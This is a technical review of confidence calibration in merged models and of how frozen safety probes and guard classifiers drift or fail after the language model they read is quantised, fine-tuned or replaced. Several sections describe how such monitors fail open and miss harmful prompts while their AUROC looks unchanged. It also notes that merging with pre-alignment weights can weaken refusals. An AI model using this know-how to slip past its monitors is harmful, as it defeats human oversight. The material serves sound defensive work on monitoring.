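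The results are less clear for text. Yoshida and colleagues also merged RoBERTa and Llama 2 models fine-tuned on four language tasks, using four merging methods and three model sizes. Label smoothing lowered the merged model's accuracy in 6 of the 12 combinations and raised it in the other 6. With RoBERTa-large and TIES, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 71.8%, while with Llama 2 and TIES it fell from 58.3% to 38.3%. They say the same failure appears in language models, which is too strong a summary of such mixed results. Someone merging text classifiers, such as guard models, shouldn't assume that overconfident source models merge better.

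### Raising confidence on purpose

DisTaC uses knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". Here both start as the same fine-tuned source model. DisTaC divides the student's logits by a temperature of 10 during training but leaves the teacher's unchanged, so the student has to make its logits up to ten times as large to match the teacher's probabilities. Without the temperature, the trained student is much more confident than its teacher. The procedure needs only unlabelled images from the task, and Yoshida and colleagues ran its 500 steps in about three seconds on two graphics processors. Most of the rise in confidence came in the first 100 steps, and accuracy on the source task stayed nearly the same.

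As the table shows, the treatment recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy for TSVM and about two thirds for task arithmetic, but it made Iso-CTS worse. A team that uses the treatment should keep the original model if that model is also used on its own, because the treated copy gives much higher confidence scores and would put far more cases above the same review threshold.

DisTaC also addresses a second problem, task vectors of different lengths. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned one task at a time with a learning rate ten times higher than the others, which made its task vector five to seven times longer. Task arithmetic then fell from 70.4% to 63.6%. If two vectors are at right angles and one is six times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the long one and 0.16 with the short one (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The short vector's update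 remains but is small beside the interference. They recommend shrinking the long vector because most fine-tuned models tolerate a smaller update well, whereas tripling the update made all eight models worse than the pre-trained one. Rescaling alone recovered little of the loss, so DisTaC follows it with distillation.

Differences in task vector length also affect confidence. A task with a long vector keeps large margins in the merged model, while a task with a short one may lose nearly all of its margins. A shared threshold of 0.90 could then send almost every satellite image to review but almost no traffic signs. The operator knows which head is in use, so each task can have its own temperature and threshold.

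### Smaller margins, but not necessarily underconfidence

Yoshida and colleagues conclude that current merging methods work best when the source models are deliberately overconfident. They advise teams to merge overconfident models and then calibrate the result, for example with temperature scaling. They assessed the calibration of the source models with a reliability diagram averaged over the eight tasks. The models were strongly overconfident without label smoothing, well calibrated with smoothing of $\alpha = 0.01$, and underconfident with $\alpha = 0.1$. The merged model's accuracy fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose, so the well-calibrated sources produced a less accurate merged model than the overconfident ones.

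The paper doesn't report the calibration of any merged model, before or after temperature scaling, so its advice to calibrate after merging is plausible but untested. It also isn't clear whether the correction would need to raise or lower confidence. Merging shrinks the margins, which lowers confidence, but accuracy also falls, from 89.9% to 70.4% for task arithmetic with ordinary sources, so the direction of the error depends on how far each falls. Suppose the sources have an average confidence of 0.98, so they are overconfident by about 0.08. If the merged model's average confidence is 0.85, it is overconfident by about 0.15, which is worse than the sources. If its average confidence is 0.60, it is underconfident by about 0.10.

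A threshold of 0.90 carried over from the source models would now pass only the cases with the widest margins, as in the earlier example of halved logits, so the review queue grows. Halving the logits changed no predictions, but here about one in five previously correct predictions is now wrong. The longer queue is therefore partly justified, and an operator who lowers the threshold to restore the normal workload would release many of these new errors. Interference can also change how the cases rank by confidence, which temperature scaling can't fix.

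The advice also has a practical difficulty. DisTaC appeals to teams that have no labelled data when they merge, and the paper describes a large labelled collection as usually impractical to obtain at that point. Temperature scaling needs far fewer labels, but it still needs a set for each task, so eight tasks require eight sets. Yoshida and colleagues did have some labels, since they chose $\lambda$ by trying values from 0 to 1 and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. Using the same held-out cases for both choosing $\lambda$ and temperature scaling introduces some bias, because the chosen $\lambda$ already suits those cases. Choosing $\lambda$ for accuracy also ignores confidence, although $\lambda$ directly sets how much of each margin survives.

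A fixed head also makes this an easy test. Many organisations fine-tune separate copies of a classifier for the same classes, each with its own trained head, so they would have to merge the heads too. Two copies fine-tuned on different halves of the classes, as in the experiments by Mai and colleagues, would have opposite biases.

### Networks that don't share a starting point

All the models above started from the same pre-trained weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a network that performs close to chance. One reason is that the order of units inside a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units and rearranging the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's function unchanged. Two networks trained separately may therefore keep the same feature in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated features. A ResNet with 50 layers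 has about $10^{55109}$ such rearrangements (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022, *Git Re-Basin*).

The mixing leads to variance collapse, in which the merged network's output hardly changes from one input to the next. Qu and Horvath (2024), in *Vanishing Feature*, trace this by splitting the output of each layer $l$ into two parts:

$$f^{(l)}(x) = \underbrace{f^{(l)}(x) - f^{(l)}(0)}_{\text{depends on the input}} + \underbrace{f^{(l)}(0)}_{\text{the same for every input}}$$

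They trained two eight-layer linear networks on handwritten digits from different starting points and averaged the weights. In the merged network, the part of each layer's output that depends on the input shrank towards zero from layer to layer, while the constant part grew and dominated the last layers. This happens partly because averaging makes weights smaller. If two weight matrices are orthogonal and have equal size, their average is $1/\sqrt{2}$ times that size. Over eight layers, this shrinks the signal from the input by a factor of 16. Constant terms added in later layers pass through fewer layers, so they shrink less. Qu and Horvath found the same pattern in merged ResNets on CIFAR-10.

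In a complete collapse, every input gets nearly the same prediction with nearly the same confidence, so the review threshold sends either everything to review or nothing. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because the confidence scores no longer rank the cases usefully. Accuracy also collapses, so a team would notice. Partial collapse is harder to spot because the model still works, but its logits vary too little from case to case.

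REPAIR, a method by Jordan and colleagues, corrects the collapse after the merge. For each selected unit, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the merged model's activation $f$ over the training data and replaces them with the averages for the two source models:

$$f(x) \leftarrow \frac{f(x) - \text{mean}[f]}{\text{sd}[f]}\cdot\overline{\text{sd}} + \overline{\text{mean}}$$

Networks with batch normalization already store such statistics, so an engineer only has to recompute them on the merged model. Ainsworth and colleagues recommend this, and report that networks with layer normalization, a related technique, merge without this problem. Qu and Horvath note that a performance gap often remains after REPAIR.

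In work on merging, "post-merging calibration" usually means adjusting the merged model's internal features to regain accuracy, as in Surgery, FeatCal and ESCal, rather than matching its confidence to its accuracy. Restoring the spread of the features will normally widen the logit margins again and raise confidence, but the size of the increase doesn't depend on how often the model is right. A team that has applied one of these methods still has to measure ECE on labelled cases and, most likely, fit a temperature.

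### A merge that improved calibration

*Git Re-Basin* rearranges one network's units to match the other's before averaging the two networks. Its fastest algorithm compares only the weights, so it needs no data. It goes through the layers in random order, finds the best arrangement of each layer's units while holding the other layers fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This takes about half a minute for a 50-layer ResNet.

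Ainsworth and colleagues merged two networks trained on different mixtures of CIFAR-100. The first network's data contained 20% of the examples from classes 0 to 49 and 80% of those from classes 50 to 99, and the second's had the reverse. The merged network had a lower loss on the combined test set than either source, although its accuracy was not higher than both. Its probabilities were also better calibrated than those of either source. An ensemble that averages the two networks' logits did better than the merged network but takes twice as much computation to run. A network trained on all the data also did better.

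A lower loss without higher accuracy is consistent with better calibration, and the design of the test suggests that the improvement came from averaging two sources with opposite biases. Each source saw four times as many examples per class from one half of the classes as from the other. A network trained on such data typically learns to favour the common classes, by up to about ln 4, or 1.4, in the logits, and on a balanced test set it is then too confident whenever it predicts one of them. Averaging the two sources should cancel most of this error. If this explanation is right, merging could also improve calibration for organisations that combine models trained on differently skewed data, but not when the sources have the same bias.

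The 2022 paper *Model soups* averaged the weights of many versions of one pre-trained model, all fine-tuned for the same task with different training settings. The averaged model reached the best ImageNet accuracy of the time, but the paper reports that averaging weights doesn't improve calibration the way ensembling does. To rule out the effect of the training settings, it compared an average and an ensemble of 20 CLIP models that differed only in their random seed. An ensemble that averages probabilities becomes less confident wherever its members disagree. If one model gives class A a probability of 0.99 and another gives class B 0.99, the average is about 0.50 for each, and the case goes to review. Averaging the weights instead produces a single model, which may still give one class high confidence.

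### Between a model and its earlier self

Merging can also combine a model with the version it came from. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this with language models before and after alignment training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave safely. There is only one task vector, the difference between the aligned weights $\theta_{\text{IT}}$ and the pre-trained weights $\theta_{\text{PT}}$, and the formula becomes a blend of the two:

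$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{PT}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{IT}}$$

The merged model is the pre-trained model at $\lambda = 0$ and the aligned one at $\lambda = 1$. The main results use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but three merging methods gave nearly the same curves. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had an ECE of 0.265, 0.266 and 0.282 with the three methods.

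Alignment training worsened calibration in tests of seven models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten answer options per question, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the pre-trained models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the aligned ones. Accuracy changed by at most three points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma models rose from about 40% to over 90%, while the 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 34.7% before alignment and 33.6% after it. A rule that reviewed answers with a confidence below 0.90 would have caught nearly all of the pre-trained model's errors but few of the aligned model's.

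Hu and colleagues then varied $\lambda$ in steps of 0.1. The table shows the results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a minimum length, and is used here as a proxy for what alignment training was meant to achieve.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | GPQA ECE | IFEval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 0.046 | 19.4 |
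| 0.2 | 43.9 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 26.6 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 0.224 | 40.7 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 0.311 | 0.329 | 48.2 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 67.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 0.471 | 76.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 0.597 | 77.1 |

Accuracy on MMLU-Pro peaks near the middle of the range of merging weights, above that of both parents. ECE rises almost linearly up to a weight of 0.9 and then jumps. Hu and colleagues call the best merges "sweet spot" models, which are more accurate than their parents and regain part of the calibration lost in alignment. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, the best merge beat the aligned parent on MMLU-Pro by more than four points and the pre-trained parent by about two. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it beat the aligned parent by less than one point.

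Hu and colleagues chose the best $\lambda$ on the same questions they used to report the gains, which slightly overstates them. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, none of the 12-billion-parameter merges in the main series matched the aligned model's accuracy of 63.3%. At the $\lambda$ that is best for MMLU-Pro, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, falls from 77.1% to 40.7%. A team that needs the aligned model's behaviour would have to stay near $\lambda = 0.9$, where the IFEval score drops by about one point and ECE falls only from 0.533 to 0.430.

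The Qwen models behave differently near $\lambda = 1$. For the version with 7 billion parameters, moving a tenth of the way back to the pre-trained model, from $\lambda = 1$ to 0.9, cut the ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.451 to 0.277 but also lowered the IFEval score from 71.4% to 56.8%. This undid a large share of both the damage to calibration and the training in following instructions. The trade-off has to be measured for each model.

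Even a good merge remains badly calibrated by ordinary standards. The most accurate 27-billion-parameter merge had an ECE of 0.219, against 0.478 for the aligned model and 0.037 for the pre-trained one. Guo and colleagues' corrected networks mostly had ECEs below 0.02. Hu and colleagues compare the merges with their parent models, but not with the aligned model after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling would leave accuracy and instruction-following unchanged, and might well reduce the ECE more than merging does, because much of the error appears to come from generally inflated confidence. Merging, however, improves accuracy on knowledge questions, so a team could merge the models first and then fit a temperature to the result.

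Going past the aligned model worsened both accuracy and calibration. Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ above 1, hoping to amplify what alignment training had taught, but the 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell steadily, to 11.6% at $\lambda = 2$. Guessing among ten options would score about 10%, yet the ECE of 0.672 implies an average confidence of almost 80%.

Merging with an earlier version also brings back weights from before the safety training. Hu and colleagues warn that this could weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, and that anyone who deploys such a merge needs to test its safety from scratch. Similarly, a guard model blended with its pre-trained parent might become better calibrated on average but miss more harmful texts, so its detection rate at the chosen threshold needs a separate check.

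## Safety classifiers that read another model, after that model is updated

Fine-tuning and merging change a classifier's own weights, but a probe's scores can change even when its weights stay fixed, because it reads the activations of a language model that someone else may update. Probes need only a few hundred labelled examples and very little computation, so operators would like to train one, freeze it and keep using it as the model changes. Most studies of this practice use AUROC to check whether the frozen probe still ranks harmful text above harmless text.

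### An update simulated with noise

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that tiny changes in a language model's activations destroy this ranking. They trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, to detect toxic comments. Its input was an embedding, the 896 or 1,024 activations that a Qwen language model computes at the last token of a comment, rescaled to length 1. They used 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and held out 2,000 for testing.

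They kept the classifier frozen and altered the test embeddings instead of updating the language model. They used three kinds of alteration, each with a strength $\sigma$. The first added an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. The second added the same vector, of length $\sigma$, to every embedding. The third mixed each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself. They then rescaled the results back to length 1.

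AUROC started between 0.85 and 0.90, fell to 0.4975 at $\sigma = 0.028$ and stayed near 0.5 as $\sigma$ grew. Accuracy dropped to 51.7%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier mislabelled 38.4% of the test comments with a confidence above 0.8, so a reviewer who checks only cases with confidence below 0.80 would miss all of these errors.

Confidence can stay high after the update because noise can reverse the sign of a logit without bringing it closer to zero. For example, a logit of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. If noise adds −4, the logit becomes −2, and the classifier gives the opposite label with the same confidence.

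### Checking the simulation

Sahoo and colleagues describe $\sigma = 0.02$ as a change of about 1 degree in the embedding's direction. That is wrong for independent noise. Each of the 896 coordinates receives its own random number, so the noise vector has a length of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$, against 1 for the embedding. In so many dimensions the noise is almost at right angles to the embedding, and the angle between the old and new embeddings is about arctan 0.60, or 31 degrees. The paper's formulas imply very different angles for the three methods at the same $\sigma$:

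| σ | Independent noise | Same vector added to all | Mixed with rotated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | 1.8° |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° | 2.5° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

The result for the constant vector is harder to explain. If $w$ holds the classifier's weights, $b$ its constant and $v$ the added direction, the new score of an embedding $z$ is

$$w\cdot(z + \sigma v) + b = (w\cdot z + b) + \sigma\, w\cdot v$$

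Every score moves by the same amount, so the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 can change the order slightly, but a shift of 0.15 or less changes their lengths almost equally. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all three methods reduced AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest strength. An error in the code, such as standardising the altered embeddings differently from the training ones, could cause the same drop for all three methods, but this is a guess.

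The collapse is also oddly sudden. Random noise widens the spread of scores within each class, which should lower AUROC gradually. According to the paper, AUROC falls by less than 5% when $\sigma$ is below 0.01. If the scores follow bell curves and noise at $\sigma = 0.01$ takes AUROC from 0.90 to 0.85, noise 2.8 times as strong should take it to about 0.71, not 0.50.

Sahoo and colleagues explain the collapse with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared logit divided by the variance of its noise. For a logit of 1 they get $1/(896 \times 0.02^2) = 2.79$, and they say classification fails below about 3. But at that ratio the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 and would reverse the sign of the logit only about 5% of the time.

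Some of the reported figures disagree. The text has ECE rising from 1.2% to 22.6%, while a figure caption has it rising from 6.1% to 26.9%. The text also says that 72% of the errors had high confidence, but high-confidence errors were 38.4% of all comments and the error rate was 48.3%, which gives 80%. A large final ECE is at least plausible, because a mean confidence of 0.73 with an accuracy of 51.7% implies an ECE of at least 0.21.

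The paper also concludes that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic and harmless text about 20% harder to separate. It compares a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned model of 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compared OLMo-3 models of the same size before and after post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning. Post-training lowered the error of truth probes at every amount of labelled data tested.

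Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble a real update, and they say the size of the drift in production updates is unknown. They still conclude that classifiers can fail catastrophically under realistic updates, but their experiment included no updates, so it can't establish this.

### Probes on quantised and fine-tuned models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested real updates of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan used four kinds of probe to detect harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Each probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, in one of six layers.

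Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Duan trained these matrices on general instructions, on refusals and safety, or on removing personal data, and tested them both as separate parts and merged into the weights. Another update used QLoRA, which trains the same kind of matrices on top of a quantised model. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and random seed.

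| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation: INT8, NF4 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation: GPTQ, AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation: W8A8 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, which aims to keep a model's outputs the same, left the probes almost intact. Fine-tuning often damaged them. Results were nearly identical whether the added weights were kept separate or merged into the model, which suggests that the new weights cause the damage however they are served.

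The percentages are less precise than the number of combinations suggests. The 720 results for separate LoRA come from only six fine-tuned models, three for each chat model, combined with different layers, probes and seeds. The QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training, so the table doesn't establish that QLoRA itself does more harm.

Probes for personal data lost 0.05 or more in AUROC in 57.1% of their tests, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusals. The personal-data probes were also the weakest to begin with, with a median AUROC of 0.848, and some of the fine-tuning changed how the model handles personal data.

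Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The fine-tuned models' activations therefore still contained the information the probes needed, but the frozen probes' weights no longer pointed in the right direction.

### Mapping the new activations back

This makes a repair without new labels possible. An engineer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models and fits a matrix $A$ that turns each new activation vector $\phi'(x)$ into something close to the old one, $\phi(x)$. The frozen probe $h$ then scores the mapped activations:

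$$A\,\phi'(x_i) \approx \phi(x_i) \quad\text{for the unlabelled prompts } x_i, \qquad \text{score}(x) = h\bigl(A\,\phi'(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose a probe reads only the first of a model's two activations, and an update to the model swaps them. The probe now reads the wrong activation, but applying a matrix that swaps them back restores its scores exactly.

Duan tested this realignment in 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair, and counted all 111 as repaired. The criterion was lenient, requiring a probe to regain only half of its lost AUROC or return above 0.70, but the actual recovery was much better. Probes for harmful requests reached 0.954 to 0.958 after realignment, against 0.951 on the original model, and those for personal data reached 0.853 to 0.861, against 0.855. The procedure made the probes much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs so that old and new activations came from different prompts,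 so each pair must come from the same prompt.

Realignment requires the old model's activations, so an operator should store them before that model becomes unavailable. Realignment also doesn't always preserve the threshold's behavior. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that realigned probes kept their AUROC but often missed their intended false-positive rate.

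### From a base model to its successors

More extensive retraining does not necessarily do more damage. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from its stronger R1 model by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with R1. The other was an instruction-tuned model from the base model's own developer.

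Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. For each model, Tsatsos also computed a "safety direction" from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. The table shows the angle between the base model's safety direction and its successor's.

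| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: change | Angle | Instruction-tuned: change | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

On 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. With only 450 prompts, the XSTest results can't rule out a loss of a few hundredths, but none of the changes resembles a collapse.

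A turn of 30 degrees does little harm to a probe because the separation it keeps is proportional to the cosine of the angle. If the safe and unsafe activations form two round clouds of equal spread, the probe keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the distance between them, and an AUROC of 0.90 falls to about 0.87. The probes did slightly better on the distilled models, where they kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved. Some of the turn is probably in directions that don't affect a probe's score, which depends only on movement along its own weights.

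*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar rotation in probes that detect whether a model recognises a test. The probe directions for the base and post-trained Olmo models had a cosine similarity of 0.72 (44 degrees) for the smaller model and 0.83 (34 degrees) for the larger. Across the later stages of post-training, the similarity stayed at 0.998 or above, so nearly all of the rotation happened in the first stage.

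In all eight cases, the new probes Tsatsos trained on the successors separated the prompts slightly better than the base models' probes did. This is further evidence against the claim that instruction tuning makes harmful text harder to detect. But the probes partly respond to wording. On the OR-Bench prompts, a classifier that saw only the text had an AUROC of 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes. An update doesn't change the words of a prompt, so a probe that relies on them may be more likely to keep working than one that relies on something subtler.

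### Probes that read distances to fixed examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, change the probe's input so that it can transfer even between unrelated models. An ordinary probe can't do this because a given coordinate means something different in each model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activations, but a probe trained on one performed at chance on the other.

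They choose a few hundred example texts as anchors. For each new text $x$, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector $g(x)$ and measure its angle to the corresponding vector for each anchor $a_i$:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}$$

The probe reads this list of angles, called the relative representation. With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 angles in the same order, whatever its size. Rotating all of a model's activations together leaves every angle unchanged.

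Probes of this kind learned to predict whether a separate guard model would label a chatbot's response unsafe. On BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related prompts, their AUROC was 0.949 on the model they were trained on and averaged 0.864 on others. On Toxic-chat, a set of real user conversations, the AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.836. The probes transferred much less reliably to model families outside the original pool. Their AUROC was as low as 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B on BeaverTails, though that model produced few unsafe responses to test on.

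Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's experiment with XSTest probes and two Qwen2.5 models, which they fine-tuned on 256 examples to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the change in AUROC in hundredths.

| Model | Update | Ordinary probe | Angles, six layers joined | Angles, single layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 4-bit quantisation | −3.6 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| 3B | LoRA | −9.7 | −3.3 | −6.8 |
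| 3B | QLoRA | −9.3 | −4.2 | −7.4 |
| 7B | 4-bit quantisation | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| 7B | LoRA | −8.1 | −0.3 | −13.0 |
| 7B | QLoRA | −4.8 | −0.1 | −6.7 |

The joined version lost far less than the ordinary probe, and joining the layers may explain most of the difference. Angles from a single layer did worse than an ordinary probe on the 7B model, but the experiment has no ordinary probe on joined layers for comparison. Angles ignore rotation, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because in these tests the anchors' activations came from the original model, so a rotation caused by the update would not cancel out. Recomputing those activations with the updated model should have cancelled the rotation, but the results were mixed and sometimes worse.

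The results for ordinary probes also conflict with Duan's. In Duan's tests, the XSTest probe held up best of the four. It lost 0.05 or more in at most 12% of its fine-tuning tests, and that upper limit assumes fine-tuning caused all of its large drops. Here, ordinary probes on the same prompts lost about 0.05 to 0.10 on average. The models and the fine-tuning data differed, so an operator can't assume a type of probe is safe because it held up after someone else's update.

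### Why real updates differ from noise

The angles in the simulation are plausible in size. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared the activations of distilled and base models on the same prompts and found average cosine similarities between 0.79 and 0.96, which correspond to angles of about 16 to 38 degrees. Independent noise of strength 0.02 rotates an embedding by a similar amount, 31 degrees, but the distilled models barely affected the probes.

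Independent noise moves the activations of two almost identical toxic comments in unrelated directions, whereas a model update applies the same new weights to every text, so similar texts tend to move together and the classes tend to stay apart. After an update, a frozen probe may be slightly misaligned with the classes, which realignment or a new probe can correct. Neither remedy can recover information that noise has destroyed. Sahoo and colleagues' advice to retrain classifiers after every update therefore suits real updates better than the noise they simulated.

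The real updates still gave different results, perhaps partly because the probes read different positions. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt, and across 18 tests of public model updates no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. Duan read only the final token of a prompt in chat format, the point from which the model begins its answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) proposes that post-training mostly preserves what a model represents about a text but changes how the model uses it to form an answer. In its tests, probes for a text's authorship that read positions within the text lost little performance when moved from base to post-trained models.

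The choice of layers is another possible explanation, because Duan averaged over six, while Tsatsos and Shire and Kim picked the layer that worked best before the update. But Duan's own comparison also suggests that probes are more fragile when they read the model's response. In 12 cases, these probes lost 0.082 in AUROC after fine-tuning, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030.

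## Fixed thresholds after 16 public model updates

An operator who keeps a probe and its threshold after a model update can't rely on AUROC to check them. If all the scores rise by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more of the harmless prompts reach the threshold. Shire and Kim measured how often this happens. They froze a probe and a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the underlying language model with a public successor, and scored the same prompts again.

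### The test

The probe is a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the prompt's tokens. Shire and Kim trained it on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and chose the layer whose probe best ranked held-out prompts on the old model. They then scored a separate set of harmless prompts and set the threshold at the lowest score that at most 1% of them reached. With 1,000 harmless prompts, that is roughly the tenth-highest score, so the threshold depends on a handful of prompts. To average out this chance variation, they trained five versions of each probe and randomly split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and one for testing it.

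For each division they computed the false-positive rate after the update as a multiple of the rate before it. The probe "fails closed" if the rate at least doubles, because the probe then flags many harmless prompts it used to pass. It "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less, which usually means it also misses more harmful prompts.

The study covers 16 updates in two phases. Two updates were each tested on two datasets, making 18 test cells. Running the same model on a different type of GPU changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3%, so hardware differences can't explain the results.

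### What happened to the 1% threshold

Every update in Phase 1 started from a base model, which is trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Six of the seven updates replaced it with the developer's instruction-tuned version, and the seventh replaced it with a newer base model. The prompts came from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, two collections of text labeled harmful or harmless.

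| Phase 1 update | Data | False-positive rate, multiple of old | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 → Instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 → Instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 71.3% → 89.4% | 0.970 → 0.967 |
| Gemma 2 9B → Instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B → Instruct | Aegis | 2.4 | 42.0% → 54.1% | 0.916 → 0.921 |
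| Llama 3 8B → Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 69.6% → 79.8% | 0.969 → 0.974 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Instruct | Aegis | 2.2 | 41.1% → 53.5% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Instruct | Aegis | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B → Instruct | Aegis | 3.1 | 38.0% → 57.0% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B | Aegis | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |

The probe failed closed in eight of the nine cells. In the worst case, Mistral on Aegis, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiple in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions. At 100,000 harmless prompts a day, false alarms would have risen from about 1,000 to about 15,000 a day. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cells.

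Phase 2 used only WildGuardMix and mostly compared instruction-following models with their successors. Five of its nine updates were single post-training steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers, and DPO trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Phase 2 update | False-positive rate, multiple of old | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
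| Llama 3 8B Instruct → Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct → Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 1.0 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini → Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base → SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT → DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO → final | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
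| Tulu 3 8B, SFT → DPO | 0.8 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO → final | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

Here the probe failed closed in two cells and open in one. When it failed open, after a Mistral update, its detection rate halved, but its AUROC fell by only 0.004, less than in the worst case of failing closed. The AUROC alone could not have shown whether the probe was raising fifteen times as many false alarms or missing most of the attacks. None of the 18 cells meets Duan's criteria for staleness, which are an AUROC loss of 0.05 or more or an AUROC below 0.70.

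The probe's detection rate on attacks rose in all ten cells that failed closed. An operator who tracked only that rate would think the update had improved the probe.

### Harmless prompts that sound alarming

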